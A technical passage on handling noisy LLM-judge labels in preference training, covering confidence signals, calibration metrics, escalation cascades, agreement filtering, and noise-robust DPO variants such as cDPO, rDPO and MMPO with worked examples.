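| Probability of the verdict token | Verdicts where the other answer was almost as likely | Confident misreadings |
| Stated confidence | Verdicts that the judge rates as doubtful when asked | Most errors, if the judge nearly always reports high confidence |
| Agreement across repeats | Verdicts that change with random sampling | Mistakes that recur on nearly every run |
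| Agreement across models | Mistakes peculiar to one judge | Mistakes that the judges share |
| Agreement after swapping the responses | Preference for the first or second position | Preference for length, tone or other content |
| Score gap within a pair | Orders that a small scoring error could reverse | Large errors, and gaps unrelated to compliance |

Running a judge several times on the same input catches a fair number of unstable labels. In *OSReward* (2026), a study of judges for computer-use agents, re-running the same judge on the same input changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, though its overall accuracy stayed stable. But agreement between runs doesn't reveal a mistake that the judge keeps making. If a judge is right on only 10% of runs, five runs will all agree 59% of the time, which is as often as if it were right on 90%.

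Disagreement between models shows that a case is doubtful, but not which answer is right. In *OSReward*, at least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases, but a vote could not identify that judge. Agreement checks can also leave out whole categories of data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a check in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro independently judged a 15% sample of most types of preference pair. Gemini's safety filter blocked some adversarial examples, so those pairs received only GPT-4o's verdict and did not count towards the decision to keep or discard data.

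Swapping the order of responses is possible only when a judge compares two of them. *SCOPE* (2026) combines the judge's preferences under both orders into one measure of uncertainty. A swap check detects judges that choose by position, but it keeps preferences that don't change with the order, like those of Qwen2.5-14B in the test by Usami and colleagues.

The simplest filter drops pairs whose scores are too close, and its main difficulty is choosing the cutoff. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on training a model for legal and other professional work, describes dropping DPO pairs whose factuality scores differed by less than 0.10, to avoid pairs whose order might only reflect variation in the judge's scores. The median gap in the remaining pairs was 0.14, so half of them were within 0.04 of the cutoff. Whether 0.10 is enough depends on how much a score changes when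 the judge scores the same response again.

### Judge noise and real differences

For the rewards in their reinforcement learning stage, Chen and colleagues measure that variation directly. They take several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts and have the same judge score every response several times. The variance among repeated scores of one response is the judge's noise, σ²_judge. When each response receives only one score, as in training, the variance among responses to the same prompt, σ²_single, contains both this noise and the stable differences between responses. Subtracting the noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

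SNR² = σ²_single / σ²_judge − 1.

An SNR of 0 means that scores for different responses vary no more than repeated scores for the same response, and an SNR of 1 means that noise and stable differences are equally large. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 for repeated scores of the same response and 0.10 for single scores of different responses. SNR² is then 3 and the SNR about 1.7. Even with this fairly good judge, a cutoff of 0.10 would let through some pure noise. The difference between two scores contains noise from both, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the noise is normally distributed, two responses that deserve the same score would differ by at least 0.10 about 16% of the time.

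Chen and colleagues use the SNR to reject unsuitable combinations of judge model, prompt, reasoning effort and number of criteria per call before paying for training. They found it helped predict whether a reward would improve during reinforcement learning, though they call it an imperfect diagnostic. The SNR measures only consistency, so a judge that always gives longer responses higher scores would have a high SNR. Chen and colleagues therefore also compare the judge's scores with the preferences of subject experts.

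### Calibration

A confidence signal is calibrated if it matches how often the verdicts are right. Of the verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

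where bin b contains n_b of the n verdicts. A filter also needs the signal to rank right verdicts above wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A judge can be well calibrated without ranking its verdicts usefully. One that is right 85% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.85 has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can improve its labels. Ranking matters more for filtering. A developer can correct poor calibration by fitting an increasing curve to some labelled verdicts, but this doesn't change the ranking.

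Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured both properties on human preferences between chatbot responses. They also tested their own signal, "simulated annotators", which is the average of the judge's probabilities over five prompts, each with examples of a different person's choices.

| Judge | Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 |
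| GPT-4-turbo | Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 |
| Mistral-7B | Token probability | 0.374 | 0.457 |
| Mistral-7B | Stated confidence | 0.414 | 0.490 |
| Mistral-7B | Simulated annotators | 0.075 | 0.632 |

Both standard signals were overconfident, and for Mistral-7B neither ranked verdicts better than guessing. These judges are old, but newer ones have similar problems.

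The probability of a verdict token measures how strongly the judge prefers that verdict to the alternatives, which is different from the chance that the verdict is right. A judge that overlooks the letter e in a response has no reason to doubt its verdict, and may assign a probability of 0.99 to the wrong one. The output format can make this probability even less informative. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that token probabilities rise above 0.999 when a judge returns structured JSON. A likely reason is that the judge has already settled on an answer in its explanation before it writes the verdict.

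Qi and colleagues tested token probability as a measure of confidence on three Qwen3.5 judges and found AUROCs of only 0.32 to 0.49. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong verdicts tend to have higher confidence than right ones, so filtering by token probability would make the labels worse. The method they propose instead examines the judge's written reasoning, including whether its steps support the verdict and whether it rests on evidence. This method reached AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.70 on the Qwen judges and 0.72 to 0.91 on GPT-4.1-mini.

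Stated confidence is often worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Reinforcement learning can worsen calibration further, according to work that *Position* (2026) reviews. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that stated scores often collapse onto a few round numbers, and that ECE alone can miss this, as it does for the judge that always reports 0.85. A model can also have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

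### Estimating reliability separately

In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) estimate a judge's chance of being right from its hidden activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading the prompt. They record the activations just before the judge gives its verdict on cases with verified answers. For each possible verdict, they subtract the average activations of wrong judgments from the average activations of right ones, which gives a direction in the space of activations. A new judgment scores higher the more closely its activations align with the direction for its verdict. A logistic curve fitted to verified cases then converts the score into a probability that the judgment is right.

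The separate directions matter because a judge's "violated" verdicts may be wrong more often than its "followed" verdicts, in which case a single direction may mostly record which verdict the judge gave. On a private auditing task, separate directions raised the AUROC of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.671 to 0.812.

The table compares the signals on that task, which has two possible verdicts, and on human preferences between chatbot responses. "Before" and "after" refer to fine-tuning the judge on examples of judging.

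| Task and judge size | Stage | Stated confidence | Token probability | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing, 8B | Before | 0.649 | 0.593 | 0.812 |
| Auditing, 8B | After | 0.497 | 0.857 | 0.867 |
| Auditing, 14B | Before | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.831 |
| Auditing, 14B | After | 0.747 | 0.866 | 0.869 |
| Preferences, 8B | Before | 0.572 | 0.636 | 0.710 |
| Preferences, 8B | After | 0.532 | 0.732 | 0.726 |
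| Preferences, 14B | Before | 0.595 | 0.710 | 0.744 |
| Preferences, 14B | After | 0.532 | 0.735 | 0.736 |

VERA is clearly better than token probability before fine-tuning, but its advantage almost disappears afterwards. It therefore seems most useful when a developer wants to use an open model as a judge without fine-tuning it first. It still requires verified judgments and access to the model's activations, which commercial services usually don't provide.

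AUROC can be high even when the judge is poor. Before fine-tuning, the 14B auditing judge gave almost every case the same verdict, yet VERA's AUROC was 0.831. For such a judge, separating right from wrong verdicts is nearly the same as finding the cases that should have received the other verdict. Correcting those labels would be more useful than discarding them.

Xu and colleagues use VERA to retrain judges, not to filter preference pairs. Their method gives more weight to mistakes on judgments with low reliability scores and repeats examples where the score and the outcome disagreed. On LLMBar's adversarial instruction-following pairs, the 8B judge reached 65.0% accuracy with this method, compared with 59.6% for the best baseline, and the 14B judge reached 70.2%, compared with 57.1%. These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from the reliability scores.

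### Setting a threshold and escalating

A judge model's confidence can overstate how often it agrees with people. Jung and colleagues tried to reach 85% agreement with people on chatbot comparisons by accepting GPT-4's verdicts only when its confidence was at least 0.85. They met the target in only one of 1,000 random splits of the data.

They set the threshold using about 500 items with human labels. The developer chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement, α, and the acceptable risk, δ, of exceeding it. The search starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, the developer counts the disagreements among the accepted items and calculates an upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate. The search ends at the last threshold before the limit exceeds α.

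The limit keeps a threshold from passing because of a lucky sample. With α = δ = 0.10, a threshold that accepts 200 of the labelled items passes only if it has at most 14 disagreements (7%), and one that accepts 50 passes only if it has at most one (2%). When Jung and colleagues used the observed rate without this margin, GPT-4 met the 85% target in only 54% of the splits.

Items below the threshold pass to a stronger judge. Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in that order. They calibrated each judge's threshold only on items that the previous judges left undecided, and divided δ among the judges so that the guarantee covers the whole cascade. If the last judge's confidence is also below its threshold, the cascade gives no verdict, and a developer can send the item to a person.

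At the 85% target, the cascade decided 63.2% of the chatbot comparisons and met the target in 91.0% of the splits. GPT-4 handled only 17.5% of the evaluations. Using five simulated annotators for a more reliable confidence signal made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as one GPT-4 call per item. With one simulated annotator, it cost about a third less than GPT-4 alone and still decided 60.9% of the items.

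Stricter targets leave many more items undecided. In a test where the calibration and test responses came from different models, raising the target from 80% to 90% cut the share of decided items from 72% to 32%. Human annotators also disagreed more on the undecided items, where an average of 81.5% agreed with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the items that the cascade decided.

Later methods try to decide more items at the same error rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain items to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, and its guarantee covers both thresholds together. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines several experts for the same purpose.

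All of these guarantees depend on the human labels, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns against treating the guarantees as certificates of absolute correctness. Jung and colleagues' proof also assumes that the labelled items come from the same distribution as the new ones. Their method passed the test with different models, but that test didn't cover how training on the accepted labels changes the responses. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore builds a loop in which a certificate controls which labels enter training and the judge needs a new certificate afterwards.

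### Items on which judges disagree

Discarding every disputed item can remove a large part of a dataset. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had six judges decide whether each of 624 citations was relevant to its claim and whether it supported that claim. The judges disagreed on 378 of the 1,248 decisions. Requiring unanimity would have removed 42% of the relevance decisions and 18% of the support decisions.

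A human reviewer settled the disputed cases. Individual judges matched the reviewer's label on 38% to 85% of the disputed relevance decisions and 43% to 67% of the disputed support decisions, so no judge could reliably settle disputes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best F1 score on support over the full set, at 0.750, but scored 0.672 on the disputed cases, where GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.671 to 0.780 and took first place.

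Many of the disputes arose because the relevance prompt also asked whether the source provided "supporting information", which overlapped with the separate question about support. Judges then split over sources that covered the right topic but contradicted the claim. Filtering would have hidden this problem. A clearer prompt might have settled many of these cases without discarding any data.

Leung and colleagues conclude that human adjudication is essential. They also suggest choosing judges that often agree with one another, but this is risky because judges that make the same mistakes agree too. The study provides only weak evidence that unanimous verdicts are safe. The reviewer confirmed all 870 of them, but was checking the judges' decisions rather than labelling the items blind. In addition, all the citations came from a single report that the researchers had deliberately seeded with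 errors.

### What a filter removes

In this example of the drawback of filtering by agreement, a developer keeps a label only when two judges agree. The judges make independent errors, each has s = 0.95 and t = 0.65, and 15% of 10,000 constraints are truly violated. The rates are illustrative and the counts are expected values.

| | Both "followed" | Both "violated" | Disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
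| Truly followed | 7,671 | 21 | 808 | 8,500 |
| Truly violated | 184 | 634 | 682 | 1,500 |
| Total | 7,855 | 655 | 1,490 | 10,000 |

The filter keeps 85% of the labels, and only 2.4% of those are wrong, compared with 9.5% of a single judge's labels. However, it discards 45% of the violations but fewer than 10% of the followed constraints, so the share of violations falls from 15% to 9.6%. Of the remaining violations, 22% are labeled "followed". The kept labels would still meet a 5% limit on overall error, so a guarantee of that kind would not reveal this.

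Filtering affects the pairs in a similar way. In the earlier example with one constraint per pair and 75% compliance, a single judge ordered 23,156 of every 100,000 pairs correctly, which was 72% of the pairs it ordered. Requiring an agreed label for both responses raises that share to 94%, but leaves only 14,299 correct pairs, a loss of more than a third.

The filter is less effective when the same constraints are hard for both judges. Suppose both judges have the split rates from the earlier example, with t = 0.95 on easy constraints and 0.35 on hard ones. On the hard half, 42% of violations are missed by both judges and 12% are caught by both. The judges disagree on the remaining 46%, which the filter discards. Filtering makes the labels on these constraints worse, because 78% of the hard violations it keeps are wrongly marked as followed, compared with 65% for a single judge without the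 filter.

Filtering can also discard violations when the confidence signal is perfectly calibrated. With these rates, a single judge's "followed" labels are right 94% of the time and its "violated" labels 70% of the time, because violations are rare. If every label's confidence is just the average for its verdict, a 90% threshold keeps every "followed" label and no "violated" ones, so no pairs can be formed. A developer should therefore set a separate threshold for each verdict and check how many true violations of each constraint type remain after filtering.

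Sending the disputed labels to people avoids much of this loss. In the two-judge example, people would review 1,490 labels, of which 46% are violations, about three times the share in the full set. If the reviewers made no mistakes, s would rise to 0.998 and t to 0.88 without discarding any data. The 184 violations that both judges missed would stay mislabeled, and only checking labels on which the judges agreed could find them.

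### Evidence from training

There is little direct evidence on whether filtering judge-labelled compliance data produces a better model. The most useful experiment would train one model on filtered pairs and another on an equally large random sample of unfiltered pairs from the same source. If the sizes differed, the result would mix the effect of cleaner labels with the effect of fewer labels. None of the following studies makes this comparison on judge-labelled compliance data.

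*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) comes closest. It tested mixtures of general preference data for DPO, with and without a filter that removed pairs in which a reward model scored the preferred response lower. The mixture without this filter had a lower overall score than the two with it. However, a mixture that used only this filter generally did worse than those that selected data by quality, and the paper concludes that preference filtering is important but not the main factor.

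*Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) compared thresholds for filtering examples. The model answered each unlabelled example seven times, and an example was used for DPO training only if enough answers matched. Requiring at least five matching answers worked better than requiring six because it provided more data, but requiring only three lowered performance. The best threshold for extracting product attributes may not suit compliance labels, and the amount of data changed with every threshold.

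Filtering helps only if the signal identifies the bad labels. *Users as Annotators* (2025) trained models with DPO on preferences from simulated users, some of them inattentive. Careless users were easy to identify when two very different models had written the responses, and filtering them out improved the results. When the same model had written both responses, the filter barely helped, although removing the truly inattentive users would still have helped. Compliance pairs also often come from a single model, so a filter that works on pairs with obvious differences needs a separate test on compliance pairs.

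## Label smoothing and robust DPO

A developer who can't tell which pairs are reversed may still know roughly how many are. Two modified versions of the DPO loss use that estimate. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats each label as probably right, so training stops widening a pair's margin once the model is fairly confident. Robust DPO (rDPO) changes the loss so that its average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. Both use one flip rate ε for the whole dataset, but cDPO weakens the push towards each labelled winner, while rDPO strengthens it. Neither can correct for spurious pairs or a judge's systematic errors.

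### The two losses

Let L(w, l) be the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, −log σ(m), and let L(l, w) be the loss on the same pair with its label reversed, −log σ(−m). Since σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m, the two losses differ by exactly the margin:

L(l, w) = L(w, l) + m.

Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, proposed cDPO in a 2023 note. It is a weighted average of the two losses:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε)·L(w, l) + ε·L(l, w) = −log σ(m) + εm.

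This is label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers, in which a target of 1 − ε replaces a target of 1. The term εm penalises large margins. The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −(σ(−m) − ε), which is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε. Training on a single pair therefore stops at

**m = ln((1 − ε)/ε)**.

For ε = 0.1 this is ln 9, or 2.2. Plain DPO has no stopping point, because −log σ(m) keeps falling as m grows.

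Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO approximates the exact loss for labels flipped at rate ε. Under such flips, the model's probability for the observed label is (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the exact loss is its negative logarithm. cDPO instead averages the negative logarithms of σ(m) and σ(−m) with the same weights, which gives an upper bound on the exact loss.

rDPO subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it, and then rescales the result:

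L_rDPO = [(1 − ε)·L(w, l) − ε·L(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε) = −log σ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

The proof that this removes the effect of random flips takes a few lines. For one pair, let A be the DPO loss under the true order and B the loss under the reversed order. The label is correct with probability 1 − ε, and rDPO then gives [(1 − ε)A − εB]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is reversed, A and B change places, and rDPO gives [(1 − ε)B − εA]/(1 − 2ε). The average is

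[(1 − ε)²A − ε(1 − ε)B + ε(1 − ε)B − ε²A] / (1 − 2ε).

The B terms cancel, leaving A·[(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals A because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. So the average rDPO loss on noisy labels equals the DPO loss on the true label, for any model and any margin. With ε = 0, both rDPO and cDPO reduce to DPO.

### How strongly each pair counts

DPO weights each training pair by σ(−m). cDPO changes this weight to σ(−m) − ε, and rDPO changes it to σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε). The table gives the weights for ε = 0.1.

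| Loss | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| rDPO | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

At m = 4 the model strongly agrees with the label. DPO barely changes the margin, while cDPO has a negative weight and pulls the margin back towards 2.2. rDPO keeps widening the margin, and its weight never falls below 0.125. At m = −4 the model strongly disagrees with the label, which may mean that the label is wrong. Compared with DPO, cDPO reduces the weight only slightly and rDPO increases it. Only the exact likelihood gives such a pair a much smaller weight, but the model would then also learn slowly from correct labels that it has yet to fit.

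rDPO works even though it puts more weight on reversed pairs than DPO does, because it raises the weight on correct pairs by the same amount, which is a much larger proportional increase when that weight is small. When the model favours the truly better response by a margin of 3, DPO gives a reversed label 20 times the weight of a correct one, as shown earlier. With ε = 0.1 there are only nine correct labels for each reversed one, so the reversed labels outweigh the correct ones and the margin shrinks. Under rDPO a reversed label has weight 1.08 and a correct one 0.17, a ratio of about 6, so the nine correct labels outweigh the reversed one. The ratio can never exceed (1 − ε)/ε, the number of correct labels per reversed label.

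At high noise rates, rDPO weights all pairs almost equally. With ε = 0.4, its weights range only from 2 to 3, so it largely loses DPO's emphasis on pairs that the model gets wrong.

The drawback of rDPO is that its loss on a single pair has no lower bound. As m grows, −log σ(m) approaches zero, but −εm/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling. With ε = 0.1, the loss is −0.48 at m = 4 and −2.5 at m = 20. If similar pairs appear with both labels, their gradients balance at a finite margin. But a large language model can learn individual pairs, and most datasets contain each pair only once, so the margin can grow as long as training continues. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training tool, notes that DPO typically widens margins by making the rejected response less likely, rather than the preferred one more likely. A long rDPO run could therefore make rejected responses very unlikely,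 including good ones that the judge wrongly rejected.

This problem comes from the logarithmic loss and not from the correction itself. The proof above doesn't depend on the form of A and B, so Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same correction works for reward models and for other preference losses. One of these is identity preference optimization (IPO), whose loss in their notation is (m − 1/2)². The corrected version is

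m² − m/(1 − 2ε) + 1/4,

which has its minimum at m = 1/(2(1 − 2ε)), or 0.625 for ε = 0.1. The correction thus raises the target margin from 0.5 to 0.625 and leaves it finite. Chowdhury and colleagues compared rDPO with ordinary IPO, so their experiments don't show how well this version works.

### The preference each loss would learn

With enough data, a model learns how often one kind of response beats another instead of fitting each label separately. Suppose a response would win a fraction 0.70 of comparisons if no labels were flipped. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, it wins 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66 of the observed comparisons. DPO fits this observed rate. cDPO smooths it again, to 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.628. rDPO reverses the effect of the flips and recovers the true rate, (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.70.

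| True preference | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.628 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.756 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

cDPO is therefore further from the truth than plain DPO. The flips have already weakened the preference in the data, and smoothing weakens it a second time. The exact likelihood has the same targets as rDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues call it biased because its average doesn't equal the clean loss, but its minimum is still in the right place.

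With ε below 0.5, the losses differ only in the size of their target margin, and so in how far training moves the model from its reference. Lowering β also moves the model further for a given margin, but no single β can undo the noise because the flips don't shrink every ideal margin by the same proportion. They reduce it by 22% when the true preference is 0.70 and by 31% when it is 0.90.

These targets describe the average over many similar pairs. If the model memorises a pair, plain DPO keeps increasing its reward margin without limit, while cDPO stops at a finite margin, which is useful protection against overfitting. cDPO therefore helps when overfitting individual labels is a greater danger than learning preferences that are too weak.

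### When ε is wrong

Errors in ε affect the two losses very differently. In the next table, the true flip rate is 0.1 and the developer sets ε to the value in the first column.

| ε used in the loss | cDPO, true preference 0.70 | rDPO, true preference 0.70 | rDPO, true preference 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.856 |
| 0.10 | 0.628 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
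| 0.20 | 0.596 | 0.767 | no finite margin |
| 0.30 | 0.564 | 0.90 | no finite margin |
| 0.40 | 0.532 | no finite margin | no finite margin |

When ε is set below the true flip rate, rDPO corrects only part of the noise but still estimates preferences more accurately than DPO. Setting ε too high makes rDPO exaggerate preferences. Once ε exceeds the share of labels that go against the better response, the formula would require a probability above 1, and the margin grows without limit even with unlimited data. In cDPO, too high an ε only makes the model's preferences weaker. If the flip rate is uncertain, a value at the low end of the plausible range is therefore safer for rDPO.

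Chowdhury and colleagues assume that ε is known in their proofs and choose it by cross-validation in practice.

### The error bound and its price

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the trained model can be than the best attainable one. They measure the shortfall in expected reward. In simplified form, it is at most of the order

[1/(1 − 2ε)] · √(d/n),

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of trained parameters. The square root is the usual statistical error from a finite sample, and the factor in front is the price of random flips. Since the error falls with the square root of n, matching a given bound takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy pairs as clean ones. That is about 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2, 6.3 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4.

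The increase comes from variance. Over random flips of a pair's label, the standard deviation of the DPO loss is √(ε(1 − ε))·|m|. rDPO divides this by 1 − 2ε, and cDPO multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. At a margin of 4 and a flip rate of 0.1, the standard deviations are 1.2 for DPO, 1.5 for rDPO and 0.96 for cDPO. At a flip rate of 0.4, they are 2.0, 9.8 and 0.4. rDPO removes the bias but gives every label more weight, including the wrong ones. cDPO is more biased but makes training steadier, so it could do better when there are few pairs.

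The bound relies on several assumptions:

- True preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and noise flips each label independently with the same known probability ε, below one half.
- The policy is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalising constant. Training only the last layer of a language model is roughly like this.
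- The features and parameters are bounded.
- Responses from the reference model vary in every direction of the feature space. The simple form above also requires the sampled pairs to do so. Otherwise the bound has a further term that shrinks more slowly, with the fourth root of n.

Developers usually train more than the last layer. Chowdhury and colleagues extend part of the analysis to neural networks, but the bound on the parameter error then contains a term that does not vanish as the number of pairs grows. The bound is also too loose to give a useful number for a whole language model. With 7 billion trained parameters and 60,000 pairs, √(d/n) is about 340 before including the constants, which may be large. The result is best read as describing how difficulty grows with ε. Because it compares rDPO on noisy labels with DPO on clean ones, it doesn't establish how much rDPO gains over DPO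 when both use the same noisy labels.

### Early experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues published their experiments in 2024, using models that were small or old for the time. In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large completed IMDb film reviews from their first 20 tokens. The aim was a positive review, and a separate sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The model wrote four reviews for each opening, which gave six pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only the pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, took 10,000 of them for training, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table shows the average reward of new reviews during training.

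| Loss | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC (hinge loss) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

rDPO matched DPO on clean labels, while cDPO ended below plain DPO. The targets explain why. The pairs had a clear true order, so a 40% flip rate left an observed preference of 0.60. If cDPO also used ε = 0.4, its target was only 0.52, which gives the model very little reason to change.

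This experiment suits rDPO unusually well because the flips were random by design, their rate was known, and there were no close pairs. Under the bound, 10,000 pairs at this noise rate are equivalent to about 400 clean ones, yet rDPO reached the maximum, which suggests that the task is easy and needs few examples. The average reward also doesn't measure whether the reviews remained varied and readable, which matters for a loss that keeps widening margins.

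Label smoothing hurt DPO but helped in a companion test that used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. With the same noisy preferences, the standard reward loss led to an average reward of 0.78, the smoothed loss to 0.87 and the corrected loss to 0.94. Results from one kind of training may therefore not carry over to the other.

The second experiment used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. Chowdhury and colleagues added no noise to the dataset and did not know its real noise rate. They tried rDPO with ε from 0.1 to 0.4, found that 0.1 worked best, and used the same value for cDPO. A language model then compared each trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives the improvement in win rate over the model before preference training, in per cent.

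| Loss | GPT-2 Large, judged by Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-7B, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3 | 39.2 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3 | 51.2 |

The order is the same as on IMDb, but the gap between rDPO and DPO is smaller, especially for GPT-2. The comparison favours rDPO, because Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε from rDPO's accuracy on part of the test set and didn't tune cDPO separately. They also don't report how much the results vary between training runs. The next section covers later benchmarks of both losses, which are a better guide to their value today.

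### Soft labels for individual pairs

cDPO gives every pair the same target, even though a judge is surer of some orders than others. A developer with more detailed verdicts can set a target q for each pair and use

q·L(w, l) + (1 − q)·L(l, w).

Training on a single pair then stops when the margin m reaches ln(q/(1 − q)). When q = 0.5, the target margin is zero, so this loss can represent a tie, unlike plain DPO.

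One source for q is the gap between two scores. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, set

q = σ(γΔ),

where Δ is the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and γ controls how quickly confidence rises with the gap. The target margin is then simply γΔ. They tuned γ on validation data. For a model with 7 billion parameters and GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, they used γ = 1.1. A gap of one point gives q = 0.75, two points give 0.90 and three give 0.96. For Reddit answers scored by net votes, where small gaps mean less, they used γ = 0.3, so a gap of two votes gives only 0.65.

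Kim and colleagues compared their method, MMPO, with DPO on UltraFeedback, the dataset with the GPT-4 scores, and SHP, the dataset with the Reddit votes. The table shows results for Gemma-7B on MT-bench, a set of chat questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Training | UltraFeedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| DPO | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| DPO without the closest pairs | 6.93 to 7.07 | 6.76 to 7.08 |
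| cDPO, ε = 0.1 or 0.2 | 7.12 | not reported |
| MMPO | 7.53 | 7.23 |

The clearest gain is on SHP, where DPO made the model worse and MMPO improved it. That dataset contained many close pairs because Kim and colleagues sampled across the full range of vote gaps. In one pair, two answers to a question about the *Terminator* films had 142 and 140 votes. The DPO model gave the first answer a 0.96 probability of being preferred, and the MMPO model gave it 0.69. MMPO also cut calibration error on a group of older preference datasets from 0.198 to 0.097. During a third pass through UltraFeedback, DPO's margins rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell, while MMPO's margins stayed moderate and its score rose.

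The gain on UltraFeedback is less certain. Removing the 6% of pairs with no score difference lowered DPO's result from 7.40 to 6.93, a larger change than any MMPO produced there. Such a large effect from removing so few pairs suggests that results vary considerably between runs. Kim and colleagues also selected the checkpoints with the best MT-bench scores, so the reported figures are probably somewhat too high. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 produced both the training scores and the final grades, so a model that had learned GPT-4's particular preferences would score well without necessarily being better.

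Vote shares are another source of soft labels. If seven of ten judges prefer a response, a developer could set q = 0.7. But judges share mistakes, so a unanimous vote can be wrong far more often than q = 1 implies. For checklist labels, the weighted vote described earlier is a better starting point because it uses each judge's s and t.

Suppose such a vote gives a probability a that the labelled winner followed a constraint and b that the loser did. If the two are independent and a tie counts as half a win for each response, then

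q = (1 + a − b)/2.

Suppose the illustrative judge, with s = 0.95 and t = 0.65, scores a model that follows 75% of its constraints. When the judge marks a constraint as followed in one response and violated in the other, a is 0.89 and b is 0.19, so q is 0.85. This agrees with the earlier count, in which 72% of the ordered pairs were right and 26% were spurious, since 72% plus half of 26% is 85%.

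The example also shows that ε means different things in the two losses. A constant q of 0.85 is the same as cDPO with ε = 0.15, and this ε covers the reversed pairs and half of the spurious ones. In rDPO, ε is the fraction of pairs with a true order whose labels are reversed, which is only about 0.03 here. A developer who used 0.15 in both losses would overcorrect with rDPO.

Well-calibrated soft labels also avoid cDPO's bias. When the true preference is 0.70 and the flip rate is 0.1, cDPO uses a target of 0.9 for whichever response wins. If the developer knows from other evidence that the first response is better with probability 0.70, a label in its favour raises this probability to 0.95, and a label against it lowers it to 0.21. Weighted by how often each label occurs, these targets average 0.70, the same as for rDPO, and the loss on each pair has a lower bound. That evidence is hard to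 obtain. If the soft labels are based on score gaps, a developer can have people relabel some pairs at each gap and use the share of labels they confirm as the target, instead of relying on a formula.

### Settings in training libraries

Training libraries usually expose ε as a setting named `label_smoothing`, but its meaning depends on the loss. In Hugging Face's TRL library, developers select rDPO with `loss_type="robust"`. As of August 2026, the documentation defines `label_smoothing` for this loss as the probability that a label is flipped. It must be at least 0 and below 0.5. The default is 0, which makes rDPO identical to DPO unless the developer changes it.

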